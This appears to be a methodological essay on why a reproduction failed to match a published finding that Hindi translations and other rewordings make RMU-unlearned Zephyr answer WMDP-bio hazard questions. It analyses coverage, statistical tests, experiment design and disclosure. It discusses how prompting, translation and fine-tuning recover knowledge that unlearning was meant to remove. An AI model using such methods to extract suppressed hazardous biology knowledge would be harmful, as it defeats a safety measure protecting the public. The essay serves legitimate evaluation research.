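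So the large effect on ELM could come from the Hindi language, the length of the passage in tokens, its subject or its chatty tone. Testing an English translation of the Hindi text and a Hindi translation of the English sentences would help to separate these explanations. If the English translation also raised ELM's score to over 50%, the explanation based on how the model splits Hindi into tokens would be doubtful.

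### One generator, ten languages

Jang and colleagues say they used the same generator, instruction and temperature for every language, so their tables show how much the choice of language matters. On the original English questions, Zephyr RMU had 36.9% coverage and 38.7% accuracy on the questions it answered.

| Translation | RMU coverage | RMU accuracy when answered | ELM coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
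| Hindi | 50.6% and 51.6% | 31.4% and 34.1% | 98.0% |
| Bengali | 42.3% and 43.9% | 33.5% and 30.4% | 98.0% |
| Arabic | 41.2% | 36.0% | 96.4% |
| Farsi | 41.0% | 35.6% | 98.0% |
| Vietnamese | 35.1% | 36.9% | 94.0% |
| German | 31.5% | 37.2% | 80.1% |
| Turkish | 31.2% | 37.0% | 91.6% |
| Korean | 31.0% | 33.8% | 85.2% |
| Czech | 30.3% | 40.4% | 92.2% |
| French | 29.7% | 42.4% | 91.4% |

Hindi, Bengali, Arabic and Farsi were the only languages in which the RMU model answered more often than in English, and its answers in those four were less accurate than in English. The model was most accurate in French and Czech, where it answered least often. One would expect this if most of the additional answers were guesses.

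ELM's coverage was highest in the same four languages, and Vietnamese was fifth for both models. RMU and ELM work differently, so part of the pattern probably comes from how Zephyr itself handles these languages.

The reference paper's results fit this pattern. Five of its most effective tests were translations, two into Hindi and one each into Bengali, Farsi and Telugu. The reproducing paper has no coverage figure for Telugu, but the other three languages are among its top four. The two teams therefore broadly agree on which languages make an unlearned model answer more often, but they disagree about the size of the effect.

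### Were the answer options translated?

The answer options are not among the possible causes of the mismatch that the team listed in the SPAR notes.

Doshi and Stickland report translating both questions and answers. Jang and colleagues report translating the questions, and their instruction has a slot only for the question. If they did not also put the answer options in that slot, their model received a Hindi question followed by four English options.

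This could matter because English biology text triggers RMU's scrambling. The options often contain the most technical words in the prompt, and they come directly before the point where the model has to answer. The Hindi results can be arranged by how much English biology text remained:

| Prompt for Zephyr RMU | English biology text left | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Original question and options | All | 36.9% |
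| Hindi filler, then original question and options | All | 39.3% |
| Hindi translation, reproducing paper | The options, if the team left them in English | 50.6% and 51.6% |
| Hindi translation, reference paper | Little or none | About 91% |

The reference paper's list of best tests gives some support to this explanation. Twelve of the paper's 25 rewordings (the 11 translations and one version of the simplified wording) change the answer options as well as the question. A rewording was the most effective test for six combinations of model and task, and each time it was one that changed the options. The ranking uses raw accuracy, so a test ranks high mostly by making the model answer.

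The reproducing team left out the simplified wording, which changes the answer options. If it also left the options in English when translating the questions, none of its rewordings changed the options, and it omitted the kind of rewording that worked best in the reference paper.

The amount of English biology text cannot be the whole explanation. Translating the questions into Korean also removes English text, but RMU's coverage fell from 36.9% to 31.0%. Simplifying the technical terms in the English questions lowered it to 30.8%. Five of the six winning rewordings are translations, so their success may be due more to the languages than to the options.

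This remains a hypothesis. Both papers now link to public code, and the translation script or a single saved prompt would show the text the model was given. The direct test is to run the same Hindi questions twice, once with English options and once with Hindi ones.

Translated options need their own checks. Two similar technical terms may turn into the same everyday word, leaving two correct answers. If the generator rewrites all four options in one request, it may also change their order, and the answer key will then point to the wrong letter. Simplifying the options can give answers away, but the reference paper shows little sign of this. On the cybersecurity questions, Llama RMU did best on the simplified version, but was still right on only 27.4% of those it answered.

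### The duplicate rows for Hindi and Bengali

The unexplained second rows for Hindi and Bengali appear in the reproducing paper's table for Zephyr RMU but not in the one for ELM. The published percentages convert into these counts, out of 1,273 questions:

| Row | Answered | Answered correctly | Correct letter has the highest logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, first | 644 | 202 | 357 |
| Hindi, second | 657 | 224 | 383 |
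| Bengali, first | 538 | 180 | 362 |
| Bengali, second | 559 | 170 | 349 |

The table doesn't label the rows by generator, so they are not evidence about any particular one. A pair is not necessarily a comparison of Haiku and Opus, because the planned rerun with Opus covered only Bengali, and a second run with the same generator or a different prompt would look the same in the table.

Whatever changed between the two rows made little difference. Coverage changed by 1.0 points in Hindi and 1.6 in Bengali. The second Hindi row has 22 more correct answers, a difference of 1.7 points, which is within sampling error if the two runs are treated as independent. By comparison, Hindi coverage differs by about 40 points between the two papers.

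If the rows compare Haiku with Opus, the choice between those two models explains almost none of that gap. The same is true of the language of the options if the rows compare English and Hindi options. The reproducing team could probably find out which comparison the rows make by checking the names of its result files.

### Sets with missing questions

The reproducing paper's Vietnamese translation seems to be missing 100 questions, its French translation 10 and the set rephrased as poems four. Refusals are unlikely to have removed exactly 100 and 10 questions, so these two gaps look more like lost batches.

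The unusual question counts also help identify the files. In both of the paper's conflicting tables for ELM, the poem scores fit 1,269 questions but not 1,273. The same is true in both Zephyr RMU tables, where the Vietnamese scores also fit 1,173 questions.

The team therefore probably used the same poems both times, although ELM gave the correct letter the highest logit on 413 of them in one table and on 364 in the other. New wording is unlikely to explain that gap of almost four points, so the most likely causes are the evaluation program and the prompt template. The two Hindi rows differ by only two points in logit accuracy.

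If the rephrased file has fewer questions than the original, comparing their scores is also unfair, because both the wording and the selection of questions have changed. Rescoring the original wording on only the questions that remain in the rephrased file fixes this.

### Testing the original model on the same set

Neither paper's tables include the original Zephyr's scores on the rephrased questions, which affects how to read every score from a translated set. In the reference paper, Zephyr RMU was right on 32.1% of the Hindi questions it answered, 7.1 points above chance. The original model scored 66.3% in English, 41.3 points above chance. Relative to that English score, the unlearned model shows about 17% of the original ability.

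But suppose the original model scored only 40% on the same Hindi questions. The unlearned model would then show 7.1 of a possible 15 points, or 47%. So the same 32.1% could mean either that most of the knowledge is missing or that the unlearned model still has about half of what the original model could show in Hindi.

The original model's score also helps check the rephrasings. If a tenth of the questions became unanswerable, a model that scores 66.5% on the original wording would fall to about 62%, a drop large enough to notice. A drop like this on English rewordings, such as poems, is a reason to inspect the text. With translations, it could come from either a poor translation or the model's poor Hindi. Translating the questions back into English with a different generator can help identify the cause. If the original model then scores close to 66% again, the Hindi text probably kept the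 content, although a good translator can also repair mistakes on the way back.

Errors in the new wording can cancel out in the average score, because questions that give away the answer raise it and questions that lose a term lower it. To find the giveaways, it helps to read the questions that the original model got wrong in the original wording and right in the new one. Some of those right answers will be lucky guesses, but giveaways should be more common among these questions than in the rest of the set.

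### Having people check a sample

A reviewer who reads the language well and knows some biology should compare a random sample of the translated questions with the English originals. For each question, the reviewer should check whether the answer key is still correct, whether a needed term is missing, whether the new wording contains the answer, and whether all four options are still distinct. Ideally, the reviewer doesn't know which generator wrote which version.

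A sample of 100 questions is enough to find serious problems. If the reader finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below about 3%. If the reader finds five, the true rate could be from about 2% to 11%. These ranges are too wide to use for correcting a score, but they show whether bad translations could plausibly explain a gap of 12 points.

A script should check the whole set for the simpler faults. It can count the questions, flag text in the wrong writing system and outputs of unusual length, search for common refusal phrases, and find questions that contain the full text of one of their options.

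### When the original set is lost

The first step is to ask the authors for their rephrased and translated questions. The reproducing team did this, but the reference authors no longer had them. The request should also cover the generation scripts, the generator's saved responses and the original evaluation logs. These logs often contain the full prompt for every question, so the set may be recoverable from them even if the authors have deleted the file.

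According to the SPAR notes, the reproducing team was working with MMLU questions provided as CSV files. If these files came from the reference paper's repository and include the translated versions, they would show whether Doshi and Stickland translated the options in practice. A team could then also translate the same questions with each candidate model and see which output is closest to the surviving text, which would help identify the generator.

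If the team cannot find the original rephrased or translated questions, it has to generate new ones. It should make one set with each of two generator models, preferably from different companies, using the same instructions and settings. If the two sets give similar scores that differ from the published one, the choice of generator is less likely to be the cause, though the original generator could still have had an effect that these two don't. If the two sets give clearly different scores, the result depends on the generator, and the team should report both scores.

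The team should finalize the rephrased and translated sets before testing any unlearned model on them. Otherwise, it may be tempted to repair only the questions that produce unwelcome results. After finalizing the sets, it should run the original model on every set and then do the sample check. It should remove any question that fails the check from every version, including the original wording, so that every score covers the same questions.

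Finally, the team should publish the complete sets, with question numbers and answer options. It should also publish the exact instructions, the dated name of each generator, the temperature, the date of generation and a list of the questions it removed. If the benchmark's terms forbid open release, the team can publish checksums of the files and deposit the files themselves with an archive that grants access on request.

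## Finding which difference causes the discrepancy

A team whose number differs from the reference paper's usually finds several differences between the two studies, any of which could be the cause. Some checks take minutes and require only the two papers, while others require new translations and weeks of work. The quick checks should come first, because each one can make some of the slower ones unnecessary.

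### The order of checks

| Check | Requirements | If the results agree | If they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculate both published tables with one scoring rule | The two papers | The scoring rule or a table error caused the gap | The models' outputs probably differ |
| Run the unlearned model on the unmodified questions | The checkpoint and the benchmark | The weights, question file and basic scoring are unlikely causes | Resolve this before testing any rewording |
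| Run the original model on the unmodified questions | The original weights | The software handles ordinary prompts correctly | The software or prompt template is probably at fault |
| Change one element at a time, starting with the prompt template | New runs and often new rephrasings | The changed element is enough to close the gap | It isn't enough by itself |

In the main case, recalculating the tables reveals no error in the Hindi results for Zephyr RMU. In both of Jang and colleagues' Hindi rows, raw accuracy equals coverage times accuracy when answered. The reference paper's percentages are consistent with 373 correct answers out of about 1,162. Giving unanswered questions chance credit shrinks the gap to two or three points, so most of the difference must come from how often the model answers.

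The second check also showed close agreement. On the unmodified questions, the two teams' raw accuracies differ by 0.3 points and their coverages by about 0.4. Matching on both is much stronger evidence than matching on raw accuracy alone, because raw accuracy is a product and errors in its two factors could cancel. The unmodified questions also test the scoring rule well, since the model leaves 63% of them unanswered. In both papers it leaves fewer unanswered in Hindi, so a different rule for unreadable answers should have caused a larger gap in English than in Hindi.

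The match does not rule out problems in the parts of the set-up that only matter for Hindi text. Hindi takes more tokens than English, so a program that cuts long prompts could remove part of a translated question and leave the original intact. If one team also translated the word "Answer:" at the end of the prompt, the model might write its answer letter with a different token, which a strict parser would reject. Printing a few complete prompts and raw outputs would show whether either problem occurred.

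Doshi and Stickland report 66.3% for the original Zephyr, and Jang and colleagues report 66.5%, a difference of about three questions. This check comes after the check on the unlearned model because it is less sensitive, as the effect of the start-of-text marker on TAR showed.

The next step is to run the original model on the rephrased questions. Neither paper includes these scores, but results from the ELM version of Zephyr are a partial substitute. That version gave an allowed letter for 98.0% of the reproducing team's Hindi questions, so a model built on Zephyr can answer that prompt in the right format. The low Hindi coverage is therefore probably due to how the RMU model reacts to something in the prompt rather than to a broken file. The substitute is imperfect because ELM training may have changed how readily the model picks a letter.

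Before retranslating anything, the team can also run the test with five solved law questions to see whether its code reproduces a large rise in coverage on this checkpoint.

After these checks, the team should start changing one element of its set-up at a time to match the reference paper. If a change closes the gap, the team should undo it and confirm that the gap returns. If a change does nothing, that element may still matter in combination with another. Suppose the model answers freely only when a better translator has written the question and the options are also in Hindi. Changing either one alone would have no effect, and the team would wrongly rule out both.

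### Splitting the Hindi gap

The largest version of the gap is 29.3% against 15.9%, or 13.4 points. Since raw accuracy is coverage (C) times accuracy when answered (A), the gap splits into two parts:

gap = (C_ref − C_rep) × A_rep + C_ref × (A_ref − A_rep)

The subscripts stand for the reference and reproducing papers. The first part is the effect of answering more questions at the reproducing paper's accuracy. The second is the effect of being right more often on the questions answered. The reference paper's coverage is 0.293 / 0.321 = 0.9128, so the calculation is:

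- Coverage: (0.9128 − 0.5059) × 0.3137 = 0.1276, or 12.8 points.
- Accuracy when answered: 0.9128 × (0.3210 − 0.3137) = 0.0067, or 0.7 points.

Using the reference paper's accuracy for the first part instead gives 13.1 and 0.4 points, so the choice makes little difference. For the reproducing paper's second Hindi row, the gap is 11.7 points. Coverage contributes 13.5 points, and accuracy contributes −1.8 because the model was right slightly more often than in the reference paper.

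The difference in accuracy when answered is also too small to distinguish from noise. It is 0.7 points for the first row, with a standard error of about 2.3. Both papers found that the model's answers were less accurate in Hindi than in English, by 7.0 points in the reference paper and by 7.4 or 4.6 in the reproducing paper. So the papers differ in how often this model answers a Hindi question, but hardly at all in how often its answers are right.

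However, the split is only arithmetic and doesn't predict what would happen if the reproducing team's model answered more often. The 12.8-point figure is based on the additional answers being right 31.4% of the time, but in the first Hindi row, the correct letter had the highest logit on only 24.5% of the questions the model left unanswered.

To match the reference paper's coverage, the model would have to answer about 518 more questions. If it got 24.5% of them right, it would have about 127 more correct answers, and raw accuracy would rise from 15.9% to 25.8%. That accounts for about 10 points of the 13.4-point gap and leaves 3.5. The same calculation for the second row leaves 1.5 points. The remaining gap is about two standard errors in the first row and less than one in the second. It could be noise, or the reference paper's translation could have elicited slightly more knowledge.

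### Could chance produce a gap of 13 points?

For a score p on n questions, the standard error is √(p × (1 − p) / n). It estimates how much the score would vary if the benchmark contained other questions of the same kind. With 1,273 questions, it is 1.3 points for a score of 29.3% and 1.0 points for a score of 15.9%. If the two runs were independent, the standard error of their difference would be √(1.3² + 1.0²), or about 1.6 points. The observed gap of 13.4 points is about eight times that.

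The runs are not really independent, because both teams used the same questions, and a question that is hard in one translation is probably hard in the other. McNemar's test takes this into account by looking only at the questions on which the two runs disagree:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Here b is the number of questions that only the first run got right, and c is the number that only the second got right. A z above about 2 is conventionally significant. The test needs the result for every question, which neither paper's tables provide, but the totals set a lower limit on z. The reference paper has 373 correct answers in Hindi and the first row in the reproducing paper has 202, so b − c is 171. The sum b + c is largest, at 575, if the two runs share no correct answers. In that case z is 171 / √575, or 7.1, and any overlap makes it larger.

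Pairing matters more for small differences, such as the one between the reproducing paper's two Hindi rows, which have 202 and 224 correct answers. If the two runs share more than 150 correct answers, the difference would be significant under McNemar's test, although it would be within sampling error for independent runs. The team could check this in a few minutes using its saved outputs.

The Latin filler text is a similar case. With it, Zephyr RMU had a logit accuracy of 33.4%, against 30.2% on the unmodified questions. The paper's separate logit-only table also shows a rise, from 30.7% to 34.2%. If the two sets of results in the first table are independent, the rise there is 1.7 standard errors, which isn't much for the best of 19 rows. A paired test might find a small but real recovery, because the questions are identical and only the text in front of them changed, but it would still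 need a stricter threshold to allow for the 19 comparisons.

These standard errors treat the wording as fixed, so they leave out the variation from making a new translation. A team can measure that variation only by producing several translations and testing each one. The reproducing paper has some indirect evidence in its two tables of logit accuracy for Zephyr RMU. For the same kind of rewording, the tables usually differ by about one point and at most by 2.7 points (for Vietnamese), and the two Hindi rows have almost the same coverage. But two runs by the same team may share a generator and a template, so these differences probably underestimate how much two teams' translations would differ.

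Publishing only the best of 42 tests biases the reported accuracy upward. If all 42 tests had the same true accuracy and independent errors, the best result would be 2.2 standard errors too high on average. That is 2.2 percentage points for a true accuracy near 16% and 2.8 near 29%.

Neither figure is close to 13 points, and the actual bias is probably smaller than either. The tests use the same questions, so their errors tend to go in the same direction, and if one test really works better than the rest, its lead depends less on chance.

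Because of the bias, a team that repeated the Hindi test perfectly would probably get a result a little below 29.3%, so 27% would be no reason to suspect a difference in method.

### A crossed experiment

The remaining possible causes include the generator model (Claude Opus or Claude Haiku) and the language of the answer options (Hindi or English). An experiment with all four combinations of generator and language can test both.

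Each generator translates every question and its four options once. The team then makes two versions of each translated question, one with the English options and one with the Hindi options. The Hindi wording of the question must be identical in both, or a change in the question could look like an effect of the options. The letters A to D, the line before the answer and the rest of the template also stay fixed, and both generators get the same instruction. The public Zephyr RMU checkpoint answers all four sets, two from each generator, and one program scores them.

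The original Zephyr answers the same sets as a control. Including the unmodified English questions, there are ten runs and 12,730 prompts in total. Each prompt needs only the model's next token, so translating the questions and having people review the translations would take more effort than the runs.

The main result is coverage, because the split traces nearly all of the gap to it. Assuming that the reproducing team used English options, the explanations predict roughly these coverages for the RMU model:

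| Explanation | Haiku, English options | Haiku, Hindi options | Opus, English options | Opus, Hindi options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator only | 51% | 51% | 91% | 91% |
| Option language only | 51% | 91% | 51% | 91% |
| Either change is enough | 51% | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Both changes are needed | 51% | 51% | 51% | 91% |
| Neither matters | 51% | 51% | 51% | 51% |

Real results would probably fall between these values. The team can measure how much the effect of each change depends on the other by subtracting the effect of Hindi options with Haiku from their effect with Opus. If the difference is near zero, the two changes act independently.

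The set with Haiku's questions and English options is also a check on the experiment. If its coverage is far from 51%, the new set-up differs from the reproducing team's in some other way, and whoever runs the experiment should find that difference before interpreting the other sets. If the Haiku set with Hindi options gives 51% instead, the reproducing team may have translated the options after all, in which case the language of the options could not explain the gap between the papers.

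The original model helps separate the effect of unlearning from the effect of the text. Doshi and Stickland's figures imply that it answered 99.7% of the unmodified questions. If it also answers nearly all the Hindi questions, unlearning caused the RMU model's missing answers. If its coverage drops in the same sets as the RMU model's, the translation or template makes answering difficult even without unlearning.

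Logit accuracy helps show whether translating the options recovered knowledge or only restored the answer format. If Hindi options raise the RMU model's coverage to 91% but its logit accuracy stays near 30%, they have restored the format without making the model rank the correct letter first more often. If its logit accuracy also rises by ten points and the original model's does not, the translation has recovered knowledge. That would be evidence against calling RMU robust to prompts, even for someone who rejects raw accuracy as a measure. If the original model's logit accuracy rises too, the team should check whether the translated options reveal the answers.

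A pilot with 300 randomly chosen questions would be enough to detect the main effect, because a difference between 51% and 91% would be about 12 standard errors even without pairing. Running the whole benchmark would help detect smaller effects, such as the 1.5 to 3.5 points that may remain after accounting for coverage. The team should also have one generator produce a second Hindi translation, to see how much coverage changes when only the wording changes.

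Even a clear result could not fully explain the original 29.3%, because Doshi and Stickland no longer have their translated questions. If Opus with Hindi options reached 91%, the team would know that this set-up can produce the published coverage, but not whether Doshi and Stickland used it. Another version of Opus might also translate differently.

If all four sets stayed near 51%, the team could try the translation instruction from the reference paper's public code. It could also run the reference paper's evaluation code on the new translations. If coverage still didn't rise, the cause could be the wording of the lost translation, an unreported change to the method or an error in the original run. Without the original questions or evaluation logs, the team couldn't determine which by running new experiments.

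## Reporting a baseline that could not be reproduced

A paper needs a baseline, an earlier result to compare its new findings with. If a team has run every check it has the resources for and still can't explain why its reproduction of the baseline differs from the published number, it has to decide which of the two to report.

### The published number, the team's own, or both

Quoting the published number takes no extra work and avoids blaming the reference paper for the reproducing team's mistakes. But that number comes from other translations, other software and perhaps another scoring rule, so putting it in the same column as new results mixes the effect of the method with the effect of the set-up. The reference paper's 29.3% for Zephyr RMU in Hindi is also the best of 42 tests, while a new result is often a single run.

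If the team reports the number from its own rerun, every result in the table can come from the same questions and the same scoring. But the rerun may be weak, because researchers usually know their own method best and spend the most time on it, and a baseline rebuilt from a short description can easily lose the detail that made it work. Readers may also blame the low score on the reference authors, who never obtained it.

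Whether the lower or the higher baseline score favors a new paper depends on what the paper proposes. Suppose a team invents a rewording that gets a raw accuracy of 22% from Zephyr RMU. That is six points better than the reproducing paper's lower Hindi score of 15.9%, but seven points worse than the published 29.3%. Suppose another team proposes a new unlearning method, and its model scores 22% on the Hindi questions. The new method seems to resist the translation better than RMU does if RMU's score is 29.3%, but worse if it is 15.9%.

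The best default is to print both the published number and the team's own, list the differences in set-up beside them, and use the team's own number for comparisons within the paper. The team should choose this rule before it sees its new results. If a conclusion holds with only one of the numbers, the team should report that. Printing both makes the table longer, and some readers will be tempted to average them, but the average would describe neither set-up. A label such as "Hindi, our translation" is clearer than the reference authors' names.

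### What the reproducing paper left out

Jang and colleagues had good reason to use their own results as the baseline. They compare eight unlearning methods, and constructing the prompts the same way for all eight makes the comparison fairer. Their main new finding, the effect of Hindi filler text on ELM, does not depend on the reference paper's Hindi score.

Reporting both numbers would not have overturned their conclusion about RMU's resistance to prompts either. The reference paper's Hindi result shows almost no recovery when scored with chance credit, as in their main figure.

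The weakness is that the revised paper mentions neither the failed reproduction nor the lost question sets, even in the appendices. It describes part of the method as a replication of prior work and says that its generator follows the reference paper's convention, so a reader would reasonably assume that the replication succeeded. The related-work section cites Doshi and Stickland as having shown that prompting can reverse unlearning, but it doesn't mention that Jang and colleagues' own Hindi translations raised RMU's raw accuracy by only 1.6 and 3.3 points.

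Lack of space is a poor explanation for leaving the discrepancy out of the paper. According to the SPAR project notes, the workshop the team was writing for had a four-page limit that excluded appendices. Lack of time is more plausible, because the team discussed the discrepancy on 14 May and the deadline was 19 May. The team could also have reported it in the August revision, but the to-do list for that revision does not include it. The list draws on comments from reviewers, who were unlikely to ask about a failed reproduction that the paper never mentioned.

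The team seems unlikely to have hidden the failed replication deliberately, since the project notes are public and its plan for a presentation on 11 May called for explaining how its finding differed from Doshi and Stickland's. Still, readers of the paper shouldn't need a separate document to learn that the replication failed.

### How much formatting explains

The omission matters most for the paper's conclusion. Jang and colleagues write that many earlier retrieval successes are "better explained by output formatting issues rather than genuine knowledge retrieval", but they don't list which ones.

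To show that formatting explains an increase, a team would normally reproduce the increase and then check whether logit accuracy also rose. Jang and colleagues could not do this for Hindi because they did not reproduce the increase. Their logits come from translations that barely changed the score, so there was little for formatting to explain. Readers can discover this only by comparing a table in the appendix with the one in the reference paper.

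The reference paper's own figures allow a rough check. Doshi and Stickland report the best test for 12 combinations of model and task, and in 11 of them that test raised raw accuracy. The table below recalculates the changes with chance credit:

| Model | Wikipedia biology | WMDP-bio | WMDP cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr LLMU | +10.3 points | −5.5 | No test raised the score |
| Zephyr RMU | +2.5 | +1.2 | +4.0 |
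| Llama LLMU | +17.6 | +16.4 | +7.8 |
| Llama RMU | +11.8 | +2.1 | −0.1 |

Five of the 11 increases remain large, at 7.8 points or more. Another five shrink to 2.5 points or less, and two of those become losses. The eleventh, for Zephyr RMU on the cybersecurity questions, falls in between. So formatting explains roughly half of the reported successes. The Wikipedia figures are approximate. Also, a different test might have recovered more knowledge than the one with the highest raw accuracy.

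Jang and colleagues tested only one of these 12 combinations with the same weights, Zephyr RMU on WMDP-bio, and the formatting explanation works well there. They tested none of the checkpoints that produced the five large increases, and four of those increases come from LLMU, which their paper doesn't cover.

A more accurate conclusion would have been that most of the published Hindi increase for the public Zephyr RMU checkpoint reflects more answers in the right format. The reference paper's figures support this without any reproduction. A broader conclusion would have required the LLMU models.

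The paper also overstates the effect of RMU when it describes the method as "successfully removing targeted knowledge". Prompting the model can't establish that the knowledge is gone, and the fine-tuning results for the same checkpoint contradict the claim.

### A correction in public

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) handled a changed result more openly. Their test uses facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They unlearn all of the facts, fine-tune the model on four-fifths of them, and then ask about the remaining fifth. If the model answers correctly, it must have kept those facts, because the fine-tuning did not supply them.

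They ran this test with GradDiff, RMU and a method that trains the model on random incorrect answers. Three of their datasets contain knowledge from the model's original training: historical dates, MMLU questions, and a filtered version of WMDP. For the fourth, Random Birthdays, they invented names and birth years and trained the model on them before unlearning.

To measure recovery, they use a ratio:

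recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning / accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning

Both accuracies are for the held-out facts. In the first version of the paper, the test also recovered the supposedly unlearned facts on Random Birthdays. Then a reviewer for ICLR, a machine learning conference, asked about duplicate names, and a few names did appear more than once, with different birthdays.

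Deeb and Roger announced the mistake before they finished rerunning the experiments, and said that early results suggested unlearning worked relatively well on the corrected data. They later published the new result and listed the conclusions that had not changed, including those for the other three datasets.

The current paper reports a recovery rate below 35% on the corrected birthdays for GradDiff and for training on incorrect answers. The original model's accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the unlearned models must have scored below 35% on questions where guessing gives 25%. The result reversed only for these two methods, since RMU's recovery rate on the same dataset is still high. The recovery rates for the three datasets of pretrained knowledge are above 88%.

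The correction also changed what the paper recommends. Deeb and Roger warn in the abstract that tests on facts learned through additional fine-tuning may overestimate how robust unlearning is, and they advise other researchers to test on knowledge from pretraining as well. In a historical note at the end, they describe the duplicates, credit the reviewer and identify the result that changed.

The note is only six sentences long and could be better. It gives no figures from the old version, so readers have to find the earlier preprint to learn the size of the change. It also doesn't explain why a few duplicates had such a large effect, and its warning about fine-tuned facts is based on a single dataset.

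Deeb and Roger had found their own error and knew its cause, while Jang and colleagues had a mismatch with somebody else's work and no confirmed explanation. An unexplained mismatch is harder to report without seeming to accuse someone. But Jang and colleagues could have used a note of the same length to give the two Hindi scores, state that the original questions no longer existed, and list the suspected causes.

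The way Deeb and Roger tested other people's work is also a useful model for fair baselines. They tried the same six learning rates for all three unlearning methods and reported the best result for each. For RepNoise, they used a checkpoint from RepNoise's creators and searched more settings than usual. They also confirmed their RMU result on the public Zephyr checkpoint, where they recovered most of the lost accuracy.

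They recommend that researchers release their unlearned models and code so that others can test them. They also ask researchers to state whether a method is meant to remove information or only make it harder to access. Neither recommendation covers a baseline that fails to reproduce. Publishers' own requirements can change from year to year, so a team should check the current NeurIPS paper checklist or the instructions for the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) before submitting. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge is another possible outlet if the reproduction itself is the main result.

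### What a shared framework can and can't fix

Many discrepancies would disappear if researchers ran the same code. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) combines nine unlearning methods, 16 evaluation metrics and three benchmarks, including WMDP, in one public program. A configuration file records the model, method, data and settings, and another team can start the same experiment with one command. More than 450 checkpoints are also public.

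They set out to fix problems like the ones in this case. For example, researchers had implemented NPO with different formulas for two benchmarks and had introduced RMU only for WMDP. A team using the framework would still have to choose each setting, but the configuration file would record the choices. That record would have helped with the LLMU models in the reference paper, because the paper's text omits their final settings.

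The framework would have helped much less with the Hindi gap. Its listed components include the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP but no rephrased or translated versions. Its three stress tests are further training, quantization (storing the weights with less precision) and reading the model's internal states, none of which changes the wording of a question. For WMDP, it relies on lm-evaluation-harness, which normally compares the scores of the answer letters. A user who looked only at that result would not see coverage, which is where the two papers disagree. Nobody saved the translations, so no framework can restore them.

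Dorna and colleagues also test the metrics themselves. They train 30 models that know a set of facts about fictional authors from the TOFU benchmark and 30 that don't, then check how well each metric separates the two groups. ROUGE, which measures shared wording, has an AUC of 0.79, meaning that if one model is picked at random from each group, the one that knows the facts scores higher 79% of the time. A perfect metric would reach 100% and a useless one 50%. The researchers know which models learned the facts, so they don't have to guess whether a low score means forgetting.

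However, flaws in a shared benchmark affect everyone who uses it. In one experiment, Feng and colleagues trained the small model Phi-1.5 on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy also rose on questions about other authors, although learning facts about one author should not help a model answer questions about another. The models in this test of metrics also learned invented facts through fine-tuning, and facts of this kind gave Deeb and Roger unusual results. A metric that works well on such facts may work less well on knowledge from pretraining.

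A framework doesn't prevent oversimplified claims from spreading either. *OpenUnlearning* cites Doshi and Stickland for the claim that simple paraphrasing can raise scores tenfold, but the only increases that large came from translations for one Llama model. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) lists both papers in its references. A clear record of the failed reproduction would help researchers who rely on the tenfold figure.

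### A disclosure paragraph and table

A disclosure should name the exact result, give both numbers, state what matched and what differed, and admit what the team doesn't know. For the Hindi result, it could read:

> Doshi and Stickland (version 3) report a raw accuracy of 29.3% for the public Zephyr RMU checkpoint on WMDP-bio questions in Hindi. When we tried to reproduce this, our two runs gave 15.9% and 17.6%. On the original English questions, our score (14.3%) is close to theirs (14.6%). They told us that they no longer have their translations, so we made new ones. The results differ mainly in how often the model answers with an allowed letter. When it does, its accuracy is similar in both studies. We have not identified the cause of the difference. We use our own results for comparisons in this paper and print the published ones beside them.

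The table should come directly after the paragraph or in an appendix that the paragraph points to:

| Item | Reference paper | Reproducing paper, first Hindi row | Reproducing paper, second Hindi row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Public Zephyr RMU | Same | Same |
| Generator | Not named in the paper | claude-3-5-haiku-20241022, according to the appendix | Difference from first row not stated |
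| Generator temperature | Not stated | 0 | Difference from first row not stated |
| Answer options translated | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Raw accuracy | 29.3% | 15.9% | 17.6% |
| Coverage | About 91% (calculated) | 50.6% | 51.6% |
| Accuracy when answered | 32.1% | 31.4% | 34.1% |
| Score with chance credit (calculated) | 31.5% | 28.2% | 29.7% |
| Logit accuracy | Not published | 28.0% | 30.1% |

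Cells marked "not stated" are useful because they show readers where an explanation might be found. The reproducing team could probably fill in its own missing cells in this table from its files. If it found the name of the reference paper's generator in the code or an email, it should add the name and state the source.

The team should send the paragraph and the table to the reference authors before publication and give them reasonable time to reply, since they may spot a mistake within minutes. The team should also ask permission before publishing anything from private correspondence, including the fact that files no longer exist. Lost files make a result harder to check, but they are not evidence that it was wrong, and the wording should not imply that they are.

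If the reference authors disagree with the disclosure, the team can print a short reply from them. If they don't respond, the team can state in the paper when it contacted them.

### Wording for three strengths of claim

"Failed to replicate" can mean anything from a missing file to a serious error. The wording should match the evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not reproduced | The basic set-up works, but the published result does not appear | "With newly made translations, we did not obtain the published increase. We do not know why." |
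| Reproduced only under stated conditions | The result appears when the team adds a condition and disappears when the team removes it | "We obtained the published coverage only when we also translated the answer options." |
| Contradicted | The original materials repeatedly give a different result, or a corrected test reverses it | "With the original checkpoint, questions and code, all five runs scored between 15% and 18%, compared with the published 29%." |

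The Hindi result belongs in the first row. The team matched the score on the unmodified questions, so its basic set-up worked, but the translations were new and the cause is unknown. The example in the second row would become accurate if the crossed experiment produced high coverage only with Hindi options.

The first TAR checkpoint is an example of the second row. In Qi and colleagues' tests, its WMDP-bio score depended on the start-of-text marker. Reporting that TAR could not be reproduced would have been wrong, because they did obtain the published score, but reporting only that it was reproduced would have hidden how easily the score changed. An accurate report would name the marker and give both scores.

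Nobody can currently make the third claim about the Hindi score, because the original translations are gone. Deeb and Roger's birthday experiment supports a claim of this kind for GradDiff and for training on incorrect answers, because the earlier result disappeared when they fixed the known error and repeated the test.

A team should also check that both studies measured the same thing before writing that one contradicts the other. Feng and colleagues found that an optimised prefix nearly restored an unlearned model's accuracy when they took the most probable answer letter as the model's answer, but helped very little when the model had to generate text. Two papers that each reported only one of these results would seem to disagree even though both were right.

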